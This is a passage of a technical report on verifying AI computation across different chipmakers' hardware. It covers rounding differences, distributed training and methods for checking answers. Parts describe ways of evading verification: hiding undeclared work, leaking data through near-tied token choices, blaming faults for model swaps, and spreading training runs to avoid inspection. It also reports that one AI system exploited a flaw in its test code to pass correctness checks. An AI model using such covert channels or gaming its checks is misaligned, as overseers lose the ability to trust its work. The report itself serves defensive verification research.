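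In September 2025, Huawei announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has cheaper memory with a planned speed of 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, meant for generating text and for training, has memory that runs at 4 terabytes a second. The first inference chip from the American company Groq has no high-bandwidth memory. It keeps weights in 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor, so a 100-gigabyte model would need more than 430 of these chips.

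The table compares five designs. The TPU figures come from Heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* and NAND Research. The rest come from the makers' published specifications; the Ascend's were announced in 2025. Makers count link speeds differently, so those figures are only roughly comparable.

| Chip | Main use | Memory | Memory speed | Links to other chips | Low-precision number formats |
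|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B300 (a GPU) | Training and inference | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | NVLink, 1.8 TB/s | FP8, NVFP4 |
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | Three-dimensional grid | FP4 |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | Boardfly, 2.4 TB/s | FP4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Text generation and training | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | FP8, HiF8, MXFP4 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | Inference | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | Direct links between chips | INT8, FP16 |

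The number in a number format's name is roughly how many bits it uses for each value. Shorter formats save memory and speed up fetching data and arithmetic, but they can represent fewer values, so designers have to choose which ones. Huawei's HiF8 and the 8-bit formats on NVIDIA's chips represent different sets of values. To repeat a HiF8 computation on an NVIDIA chip, a verifier has to emulate the format in software, which is slower and may introduce errors of its own.

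Specialised chips also complicate the records a verifier needs. An operator may process a prompt on one type of chip, send the key-value cache over a network, and generate the answer on another type. To repeat the work, a verifier needs to know which chip did each part and what data passed between them. This is true even if one company supplied all the hardware.

Chips with different designs can share a manufacturer. Google worked with Broadcom on the TPU 8t and with MediaTek on the 8i, but NAND Research lists the same TSMC process for both. TSMC's records could therefore help a verifier count both kinds of chip, even though their results would be difficult to compare.

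### Electricity and training across several sites

NVIDIA's B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. A million of them would need 1.4 gigawatts before cooling and networking, which is more than a large nuclear reactor usually supplies. Few places have that much spare power, and a new transmission line often takes longer to build than a data centre. A developer that wants more chips than one location can power has to split them between sites.

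Splitting AI work across sites is fairly easy for inference, because separate sites can answer separate users. Training is harder because, in the usual method, each group of chips processes different examples, works out how the weights should change, and averages its results with those of the other groups before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every site has to send 2 terabytes per step. Sending that over a one-terabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds, the chips could spend more time idle than computing.

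Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train by itself for many steps before averaging. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps and use one byte for each weight, each exchange takes 8 seconds after about 1,000 seconds of computation, so the chips lose less than 1% of their time. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

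In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread across three continents and measured how long they spent exchanging results. At its largest, the run used 14 machines with eight NVIDIA H100s each. The machines exchanged results every 100 steps, in 8-bit rather than 32-bit numbers, which cut the traffic 400-fold. With machines on all three continents, 38 minutes of computation were typically followed by an exchange of nearly eight minutes, so the chips were computing about 83% of the time. With machines only in the United States, an exchange took less than two minutes and the chips were computing 96% of the time.

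A training run on 112 chips is weak evidence that a developer could train a leading model on small, scattered sites, because each group of chips has to hold a complete copy of the model, and leading models are far larger than the one in that run. But large developers do spread training over a few very big sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and it designed the network for its newest TPUs to connect up to 134,000 chips in one data centre and up to a million across sites.

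If training were spread across sites, inspectors would have to visit more places and combine their findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for all the work done at known data centres, and ruling out both hidden data centres and large collections of chips spread over many places. Training across sites makes the second task harder, because a site that looks too small to matter may be contributing to a much larger run. Traffic between sites could expose such a run, but the methods that make this kind of training practical also make the traffic smaller and less frequent. At known sites, inspectors could record the traffic with network taps on the outside links, if they had found every link.

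### Will the variety last?

Physics only partly supports Ashiba Research's forecast that the variety in AI hardware is permanent. The memory bottleneck gives companies a lasting reason to build several types of chip, but no reason to buy them from several makers, let alone from makers in rival countries. One company could sell a chip for training, another for reading prompts and a third for generating text, all with the same software. Google is already moving this way. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two more eighth-generation versions, one of them for confidential work by governments and regulated companies.

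The history of computing also gives reason for doubt. In the 1950s each new computer design had its own instruction set, so programs for one machine wouldn't run on the next. IBM changed this in 1964 with the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes and prices that could all run the same programs, and the company dominated business computing for another two decades. Babbage (2026) recounts this history in *Compatibility and Fragmentation in the AI Era* but expects more fragmentation now, and quotes the computer scientist David Patterson's 2019 prediction of a "Cambrian explosion" of new architectures.

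NVIDIA is the obvious candidate for a similar position in AI. Programmers have built on its CUDA software since 2007, so new methods usually work there first. A customer who switches to a cheaper chip may spend more on new kernels and staff training than the chip saves. NVIDIA also buys scarce parts on a scale that few rivals can match. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to more than 75% at the end of 2025. When memory is short, a rival with a good chip design may be unable to make many chips.

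Common standards reduce the problems caused by differences between chips, but they don't eliminate those differences. In 2023 a group of companies including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Microsoft agreed on a family of short number formats called MX. Huawei announced support for two of them in the Ascend 950. But NVIDIA also promotes its own 4-bit format, and Huawei promotes its own 8-bit format, because a chipmaker can gain speed or accuracy by departing from the standard.

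Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular machine, have a similar effect. If every programming language needs its own compiler for every type of machine, six languages and five machines require 30 compilers. Programmers reduced this work by translating each language into a common intermediate form, and that form into instructions for each machine, which takes 11 translators. AI programmers now use the same idea. Someone who writes a kernel in Triton, a language from OpenAI, can compile it for NVIDIA and AMD chips, and Huawei maintains a version of Triton for its Ascend chips. Engineers still have to tune the kernel for each chip, and the compiled versions may round numbers differently.

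AI systems can increasingly do this tuning themselves, and Babbage suggests that AI may help break down the barriers between architectures. Easier tuning weakens NVIDIA's software advantage and helps smaller chipmakers survive, which favours variety. But it could also let customers move all their work to whichever chip is cheapest, and manufacturing economics would then favour the company with the largest volume. For the next several years, export controls and China's effort to replace American chips are stronger reasons to expect variety than physics, because they keep a second group of chipmakers in business even when their chips are slower.

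If AI systems can write kernels cheaply, that could help or hinder verification. A verifier could have an AI system write a second version of a kernel for its own chips and compare the results. But if every company generates private kernels for its own hardware, far fewer people will use each one and notice its errors, and automatic tests may not catch them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that wrote fast kernels for NVIDIA chips. The company had to revise its claims after outsiders found that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code to avoid the check for correct results.

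## Why the same model gives different results on different chips

A regulator who runs an approved model on NVIDIA chips should expect some answers to differ from those an honest company gets from the same model on Huawei chips. Most differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different chips add in different orders. Results can also differ because some operations vary at random, chips approximate certain functions differently, and some software has bugs.

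### Rounding and the order of addition

AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a few significant digits and an exponent. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. A chip that computes 257 in this format has to round it. Since 257 is exactly halfway between 256 and 258, the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256.

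This makes the sum of 256, 1 and 1 depend on the order of addition. From left to right, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding the other 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, which is correct. Both calculations follow the rules of the format, yet their results differ by nearly 1%.

Most kernels limit such errors by keeping running totals in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, and rounding to BF16 only at the end. But two totals that differ only in the last digit can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and become different BF16 numbers. The order of addition also still matters when the format has more digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different results in 64-bit arithmetic.

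### What determines the order

At the lowest level, the order of addition depends on the chip's matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds up the products. On NVIDIA's A100, the unit adds eight products to a running total in one step, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, and software cannot change this. Chipmakers leave many of the details undocumented, so researchers infer them by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that such tests showed NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 add with 24, 25 and 26 bits of precision respectively, so the three chips can round the same sum differently. These inferences can be wrong. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found that an existing model of the V100's unit gave different results from the real chip for some inputs.

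The kernel sets the order of addition above that level. It divides a long sum among many parallel threads, then combines their partial sums. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: each thread adds the numbers it holds, a group of threads combines its results (32 threads on NVIDIA's chips, 64 on AMD's data-centre chips), and the groups then combine theirs. Changing the number of threads changes which numbers are added together first. Programmers choose the number of threads for speed, and the fastest choice differs from chip to chip.

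In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using identical inputs and NVIDIA's own library. None of the seven gave bitwise identical results on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Automatic tuning, which times many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, picked the same version on all three chips for only three of nine multiplications. When they repeated the search on a single chip, the choice changed for one of the nine, because the fastest versions were almost equally fast.

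The order can also depend on the number of users. Operators process requests in batches, and the library may switch to a different kernel when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company installed kernels whose reduction order does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same, which is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the differences.

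Finally, large models need several chips, and each may compute part of a sum. A sum of 1,000 products becomes two sums of 500 on two chips, or four sums of 250 on four chips, and the chips then combine the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the same competition maths problems using one, two, four and eight GPUs. The model's outputs differed in all four cases, and its accuracy varied by more than 4%.

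*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that the number format affected results most, followed by the algorithm used for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones), and then the model of chip. Batch size and the number of chips usually mattered less. Chips of the same model gave identical bits under the same conditions, even when they belonged to different cloud companies.

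### Races, approximations and bugs

Rounding differences are repeatable. The same program gives the same bits each time it runs on the same chip with the same batch size. Results can vary randomly between runs when threads race, as in an atomic add, where each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on tiny differences in timing, so even the machine's owner can't reliably reproduce the result.

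Researchers disagree about how much races matter. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute changes of order to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines replies that generating text normally involves no atomic adds, and it got identical bits after repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this view. In its tests of models from several developers, the only true randomness came from certain kernels that unpack compressed integer weights. Races are a bigger problem in training, where some common kernels still use atomic adds to work out how the weights should change.

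Chips can also give different results because they approximate some functions differently. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires additions and multiplications to be correctly rounded, but not exponentials, which attention uses constantly. NVIDIA's chips compute exponentials and reciprocals with built-in lookup tables, and the results can be off by up to two units in the last digit. These errors are the same every time on one type of chip, but differ on chips with different tables.

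Bugs can cause much larger differences. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that reduced the quality of answers in August and September 2025. On TPUs, the software had sometimes discarded the most probable token because parts of the calculation ran at different precisions and produced different top tokens. Engineers fixed this and removed an earlier workaround, which exposed a compiler fault. The step that finds the most probable tokens then occasionally returned entirely wrong ones, but only with some model configurations and batch sizes. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

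### Five makers' chips compared

*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison across chipmakers, the five-chip experiment that Ashiba Research cites. The team created 100,000 variants by joining random fragments of about 4,000 real models and replacing some operations with similar ones, then ran them with random inputs. The table covers the 87,840 variants that ran on all five chips. More than a tenth of the variants failed on the Huawei and Apple chips because the chips' software did not support some operation.

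| Chip | Variants that agreed with the NVIDIA H200 | Flaws or inconsistencies found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 99.8% | 4 |
| Intel Max 1100 | 99.6% | 3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 94.9% | 13 |
| Apple M4 Pro | 85.9% | 11 |

The team also found one flaw or inconsistency on the NVIDIA chip. That makes 32 in all, but the total in the paper's abstract is 40, so the counts are approximate.

Two outputs counted as agreeing if every pair of numbers differed by no more than 0.0005 plus 0.01% of the value, so they did not have to be bitwise identical. This allows a difference of about 0.0006 for numbers near 1, and about 0.0005, or half the value, for numbers near 0.001. Differences from ordinary rounding will usually pass this test, so the remaining disagreements mostly come from other problems.

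Some differences were plain faults. One operation on the Huawei chip returned 8-bit integers where the program expected 64-bit ones, and others reduced the precision of their inputs without warning. Most of Huawei's faulty operations are used in training, so they matter less to a company that only runs a finished model. On the Apple chip, a common operation that adds a border to a block of data could overwrite the data if the border was too large. In other cases, no chip was clearly wrong. When a program divided a positive integer by zero, which has no defined answer, NVIDIA's chip returned 4,294,967,295, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned the original number plus one. Another operation had a race condition and gave three different outputs in 10,000 runs on AMD's chip, but always gave the same output on NVIDIA's.

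Randomly assembled programs reach such odd cases more often than a working language model does, so the 5.1% disagreement for Huawei is not an estimate of how often an Ascend chip would give a customer a wrong answer. The experiment also used one chip at a time, so it left out the differences that arise when several chips split a sum between them.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on three NVIDIA chips and Huawei's Ascend 910 in conditions closer to normal use, repeating each test 50 times alongside other requests. The models' token probabilities fluctuated by almost the same amount on all four chips. The study compared each chip only with itself, so it indicates that Huawei's chip is no less consistent than NVIDIA's, but it doesn't show whether Huawei's and NVIDIA's chips give the same results.

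### AlphaFold 3 on TPUs, GPUs and CPUs

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. It generates five candidate structures for each random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, and ranks them by its own confidence. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) measured how often a change of hardware put a different candidate first when the inputs, weights and seeds stayed the same. The main experiment covered 60 protein complexes with five seeds each, or 300 predictions per chip.

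| Change | Predictions with a different top candidate |
|---|---|
| Compiling the program again on the same TPU | 0% |
| Compiling it again on the same NVIDIA L4 | 7.3% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% |
| TPU v6e to NVIDIA L4 | 20.7% |
| NVIDIA H100 to A100 | 20.7% |
| TPU or L4 to an Intel CPU | 15.8–19.2% |

The two TPUs had the same maker and compiler version, yet their results differed almost as often as those of a TPU and an NVIDIA chip. The changes on the L4 after recompiling probably came from automatic tuning, because they disappeared when Pazienza turned the tuning off.

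The practical effect was small. When the top candidate changed between the two TPUs, the smaller molecule's position typically shifted by 0.18 ångströms, a fraction of an atom's width. Changing the TPU switched the top prediction between correct and incorrect in 3.7% of cases, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. The candidates often had nearly equal scores, so a small numerical change was enough to reorder them.

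Higher precision nearly removed the difference between platforms. AlphaFold 3 normally runs its main network in BF16 and the rest in FP32. By default, TPUs round the inputs of FP32 matrix multiplications to 8 significant bits and GPUs round them to 11, while CPUs keep all 24, so the same source code led to different arithmetic. When Pazienza ran the main network in FP32 and also requested the highest precision for matrix multiplications, disagreement between the TPU v6e and the L4 fell from 20.7% to 0.3%, and it was at most 2.0% for any pair of the five accelerators. With either change alone, disagreement between the v6e and the L4 stayed at about 20%.

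A verifier can't reliably check an ordinary run by repeating it at higher precision, because moving to higher precision on the same chip changed the top candidate in 15.7–25.0% of predictions. The prover would have to use the higher precision too, which makes the computation slower.

### How one token changes a whole answer

Small numerical differences can visibly change a language model's output probabilities, especially those far from 0 or 100%. The model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidates, the probability of one is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is its lead in score. If rounding adds 0.1 to *d*, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Probabilities between about 20% and 80% fluctuated widely, while those near 0 or 100% barely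 changed.

Rounding therefore changes the chosen token mainly when two candidates are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model was set to always pick the most probable token, so it wrote a different word in each run. That word became part of the input for every later token, so the two runs were then continuing different texts.

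The risk that two chips give different answers grows with the length of the answer. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of changing somewhere, and a 5,000-token answer more than 99%. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are therefore especially likely to diverge. Mixture-of-experts models can diverge even before they choose a token, because a small numerical difference may send the data to a different sub-network.

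Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a small set of competition problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. In FP32, both standard deviations fell to zero. On a larger set of maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, so average performance can be fairly stable while individual answers change. Training can behave similarly. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, compares training on NVIDIA's Hopper chips with training on other GPUs. The model's error differed from step to step, but the average difference stayed within a thousandth.

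### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating

If the company's Huawei service gives the regulator a different answer, that is weak evidence that the company swapped the model. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that changing only the number format, from BF16 to another 16-bit format on the same hardware, changed the text for 49–100% of prompts. Suppose that honest runs on the two makers' chips differ for 90% of long prompts, and that a substituted model's output differs for all of them. One mismatch then multiplies the odds that the company cheated by only about 1.1, and ten independent mismatches multiply them by less than three.

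A bizarre answer also doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate change. Another of Anthropic's TPU faults could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and its explanation fits the technical evidence, but users who saw only the answers could not have ruled out a deliberate change.

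A cheater can exploit this uncertainty. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a prover that adds undeclared requests to a batch, modifies its software to make room for hidden work, or sends secret messages through its choice between nearly tied tokens. If 1% of tokens are close enough to a tie to carry one bit each, a 1,000-token answer can hide 10 bits. A service that gives a million such answers a day could leak about 1.25 megabytes daily. That is enough for passwords or documents, though leaking a 100-gigabyte model would take more than 200 years.

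A company could also send some requests to a cheaper model and, if caught, blame a compiler bug. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to trace faults in their own systems, even with full access, so an outside regulator would struggle to disprove the excuse quickly. The excuse is much harder to defend if the company has to record its chip model, software versions, number of chips and batch sizes before it learns which answers the regulator will test. The regulator can then repeat the run under the recorded conditions, or at least estimate how much the results should differ if the company ran the model it claimed.

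## Recomputing a workload on other hardware

A regulator with NVIDIA chips has three possible ways to check an answer from a company's Huawei chips by recomputing it. Both sides can use software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip, the regulator can imitate the company's chip in software, or it can accept small differences and decide in advance how large they may be. Researchers have made all three work to some degree, but mostly between NVIDIA chips.

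The regulator can feed the prompt and the company's whole answer through the model together and read off the model's scores at every position, rather than generate the answer again one token at a time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say this method often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. It also stops a near-tie between two tokens from spoiling the comparison, because the regulator's copy always continues from the company's token, even where it would have picked another. For a bit-for-bit match, though, the regulator has to follow the original steps, because processing a whole answer at once uses different kernels from generating it.

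### One order of addition for every chip

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a library of kernels that carry out the same operations in the same order on different GPUs. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. RepOps computes many of these numbers in parallel, since they don't affect one another, but it adds up the products for each number in sequence. Because it doesn't split each sum among threads, as ordinary kernels often do, it leaves some of the chip's capacity unused. RepOps also has its own versions of exponentials and similar functions, which different chips would otherwise approximate in different ways.

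According to the paper's introduction, large matrix multiplications take under 30% longer with RepOps than with ordinary FP32 software, but its benchmarks show about 35% on NVIDIA's T4 and 60–70% on the RTX 3090. Whole models slow down more. Running a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, and training it took 67% longer on the A100 and 374% longer on the T4. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, inference on a larger A100 took 98% longer and fine-tuning took 126% longer. Commercial services mostly use shorter and faster number formats than FP32, so switching to RepOps would slow them down more. RepOps also guarantees matching results only when the whole model runs on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models.

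Cooper and colleagues save memory by storing weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 inside the chip, just before use. Their ReproFuse kernels may split a long sum into segments, but the split depends only on the dimensions of the matrices, and the kernels always combine the segments in the same order. ReproFuse runs on the chip's general-purpose units, which follow the IEEE floating-point standard, instead of the matrix units, whose arithmetic changes between chip generations. Its matrix multiplications gave bitwise identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases.

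The team then ran three language models on four sets of problems. With ordinary software, 31% to 100% of the problems in each set produced different text on at least two of the three chips. With ReproFuse, only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and problem set produced different text. The team traced that difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The underlying numbers matched less often than the text. The score gap between the top two tokens was bitwise identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but at only 9.6% when one of the chips was an H100. A verifier who compared hashes of internal values would still find many mismatches.

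Without the matrix units, some calculations run at least ten times slower. The slowdown matters less when a chip generates text for a few users, because memory speed is then the main limit. In principle, the method works on any vendor's chip that implements FP32 arithmetic correctly, but Cooper and colleagues call a bitwise match between vendors an open problem.

### Finding the first disputed step

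When honest runs give identical bits, a referee with a weak computer can settle a dispute between providers with powerful ones. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers, and the referee steps in if their results differ.

1. Each provider hashes the state of the model every 400 steps, which gives 20 hashes, and sends them to the referee.
2. The referee finds the last hash on which the providers agree. Both rerun the next 400 steps with a hash every 20 steps, and then rerun the disputed 20 with a hash at every step. This isolates a single step that both began from the same state and finished in different ones.
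3. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers send a hash for each operation, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs.
4. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there or where its inputs came from, the referee consults the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee computes that one operation.

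With 20 hashes at each level, a provider reruns less than 6% of the training, because 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 is about 0.053. It also has to store the 20 original states, which takes a few hundred gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. It accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong one if they all cheat.

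Two governments could act as the providers, with a third country as referee. But the search requires bitwise identical arithmetic. If the two sides' chips round differently, their hashes diverge at the first harmless rounding difference, and the referee examines an operation that both sides performed honestly.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) lets different GPUs add numbers in different orders. The trainer computes in higher precision than it needs, rounds the results to the lower precision, and logs which way it rounded the close cases so that an auditor on a different GPU can round them the same way. Arun and colleagues estimate that this adds 20–40% to training time and produces a log of 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would produce a log of 1.8 terabytes. They also object that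 rounding errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

### What it costs to freeze the software

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues against making every run reproducible, on the grounds that this gives up the chipmakers' mature libraries, requires engineers to redesign many kernels by hand, and restricts accelerators that are "fundamentally nondeterministic by design". RepOps's overheads support the complaint about efficiency for software whose results have to match across different chips. Reproducibility adds much less overhead when the prover and verifier own the same type of chip.

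*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels, which made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, reduce throughput by about 20%. It also cites the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, where DeepSeek claims that a full set of deterministic, batch-invariant kernels adds minimal overhead, and negligible overhead when generating text. DeepSeek uses these kernels in its own models, which is evidence that a leading developer finds the overhead acceptable.

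In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that fixes the type of chip, the driver and the exact software for each request. They report that their deterministic kernels reach 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library on H100-class chips. Every output hash matched in 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but none matched between an A100 and an H100, even though the scores differed by only about one ten-millionth. The team also found that faulty memory had caused some mismatches during testing, which means an honest prover can fail an exact check because of broken hardware. It now requires operators to turn on error correction.

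The prover may not need special kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* obtained identical bits from unmodified software by repeating the original conditions, which is also evidence against the claim that GPUs are nondeterministic by design. A prover can then update its software at any time, as long as the verifier can still get the old version. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA from version 12.8 to 12.9 left results on the A100 unchanged, while updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. For many provers, keeping records and handing over private kernels may be a bigger obstacle than lost speed.

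Batch-invariant kernels can make it harder to detect undeclared requests that a prover adds to a batch. With ordinary kernels, such a request can change the rounding in the declared requests' results. Batch-invariant kernels remove that evidence, so a verifier looking for hidden work might want the prover to keep using ordinary kernels.

### Imitating the original chip

To repeat an NVIDIA inference run exactly, a verifier needs a record of five things, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*:

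1. the model of chip;
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the service used;
3. how the prover divided the model among its chips, both for reading prompts and for generating text;
4. the version of each piece of software, and any custom kernels;
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If a server reads some prompts while it generates text for other users, the record must also include each request's stage and length. The method fails if the software uses atomic adds. To reproduce the chosen tokens as well as the scores, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed.

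The verifier doesn't always need the same chip model as the prover. In a test with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the H100 and the newer H200 gave identical bits, as did two versions of the A100. The A40 and the L40S matched none of the others.

A verifier without a suitable chip can use the paper's emulator, which runs entirely on CPUs. To imitate a matrix unit, the emulator lines up the products with the largest one, cuts off the bits that the real unit would drop, and adds what remains. It looks up exponentials in a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's recorded outputs for every possible 32-bit input. It also uses a catalogue of which kernel NVIDIA's library chooses for each matrix size, so that it can follow that kernel's order of addition.

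The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights and 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. For an attention block on an A100 with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values the emulator computed matched the chip's. The feed-forward block matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the chips used NVIDIA's open-source kernels. The complete model also matched on the A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. But on the H100, with a 100-token input, NVIDIA's closed library selected an undocumented kernel for one matrix multiplication, and 37.9% of that multiplication's output values differed from the emulator's.

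*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also simulates NVIDIA's matrix units on a CPU, and it describes how to work out an undocumented unit's rules. One test adds 1, −1 and a very small number. The correct answer is the small number, but the unit returns zero if the number is too small for the bits it keeps. The team counted those bits by shrinking the number until the result became zero. Other tests showed that the H100's generation of chips adds 16 products at a time, twice as many as the A100's. The simulator matched real chips from three generations on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. It requires only the type of GPU as a starting point, but it covers only matrix multiplication, and the team has not yet connected it to a complete model.

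Emulation is slow, and estimates of how slow vary widely. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers a daily check of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, the check takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three large server CPUs could perform that many ordinary operations in a day, and the paper suggests allowing at least ten times as many CPUs for emulation, or about 30. This estimate is based on the CPUs' advertised speed. Hawkeye's simulator took 41–53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, or about 3 billion operations a second. At that rate, the daily check would need roughly 15,000 such processors.

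Badash and colleagues had not optimised their code, so the overhead of emulation could be far lower than they measured. For now, a verifier would do better to run routine checks on matching GPUs and use emulation only for the few results that the two sides dispute.

### Accepting small differences

A verifier who can't reproduce the exact bits has to decide which differences are innocent. Karvonen and colleagues do this with the tokens themselves. When a service chooses the next token at random, its software typically adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same random seed can add the same numbers. The method, Token-DiFR, then measures how far the provider's token falls short of the verifier's favourite:

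*δ* = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.40 for "Queens" and 12.37 for "New". If the provider chose "New", *δ* is 0.03, which rounding could explain, though it could hardly explain the *δ* of 3.4 that would result from choosing a token with a total of 9. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's exactly and have a *δ* of zero, so the verifier can learn little from a single token. It caps extreme values and averages *δ* over many tokens.

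To set the threshold, the verifier collects scores from honest runs on hardware it trusts, covering every type of chip and software it will accept. Karvonen and colleagues judged their detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, at which one honest batch of tokens in 100 fails. They tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights on A100 and H200 chips. For the 8-billion-weight models, a few hundred tokens were enough to distinguish the real model almost perfectly from a version with 4-bit weights. When the provider changed only the key-value cache, storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, the test needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

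Every extra type of chip the verifier accepts widens the range of innocent differences, which makes cheating harder to detect. With honest runs from both A100s and H200s in the reference set, the standard test failed to detect two small changes to the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. One raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, from 1.0 to 1.1. The other was a deliberate bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes. Giving more weight to rare, large deviations also improved detection on mixed hardware.

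The verifier also has to decide which software counts as honest. For the largest model, running a different serving program on the same type of chip caused differences about as large as those from the shortened cache. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from the honest set because including it would have hidden the shortened cache. A regulator who wanted one tolerance for both NVIDIA and Huawei chips would face the same choice, probably with larger differences.

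Verification is also harder when companies convert a model for their own chips. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested whether Token-DiFR can recognise models that an attacker has designed to turn malicious when converted to 4 bits. The method also flagged honest 4-bit versions of all three base models, because it compared them with the full-precision originals. The regulator would therefore need an approved copy of the converted model to compare against.

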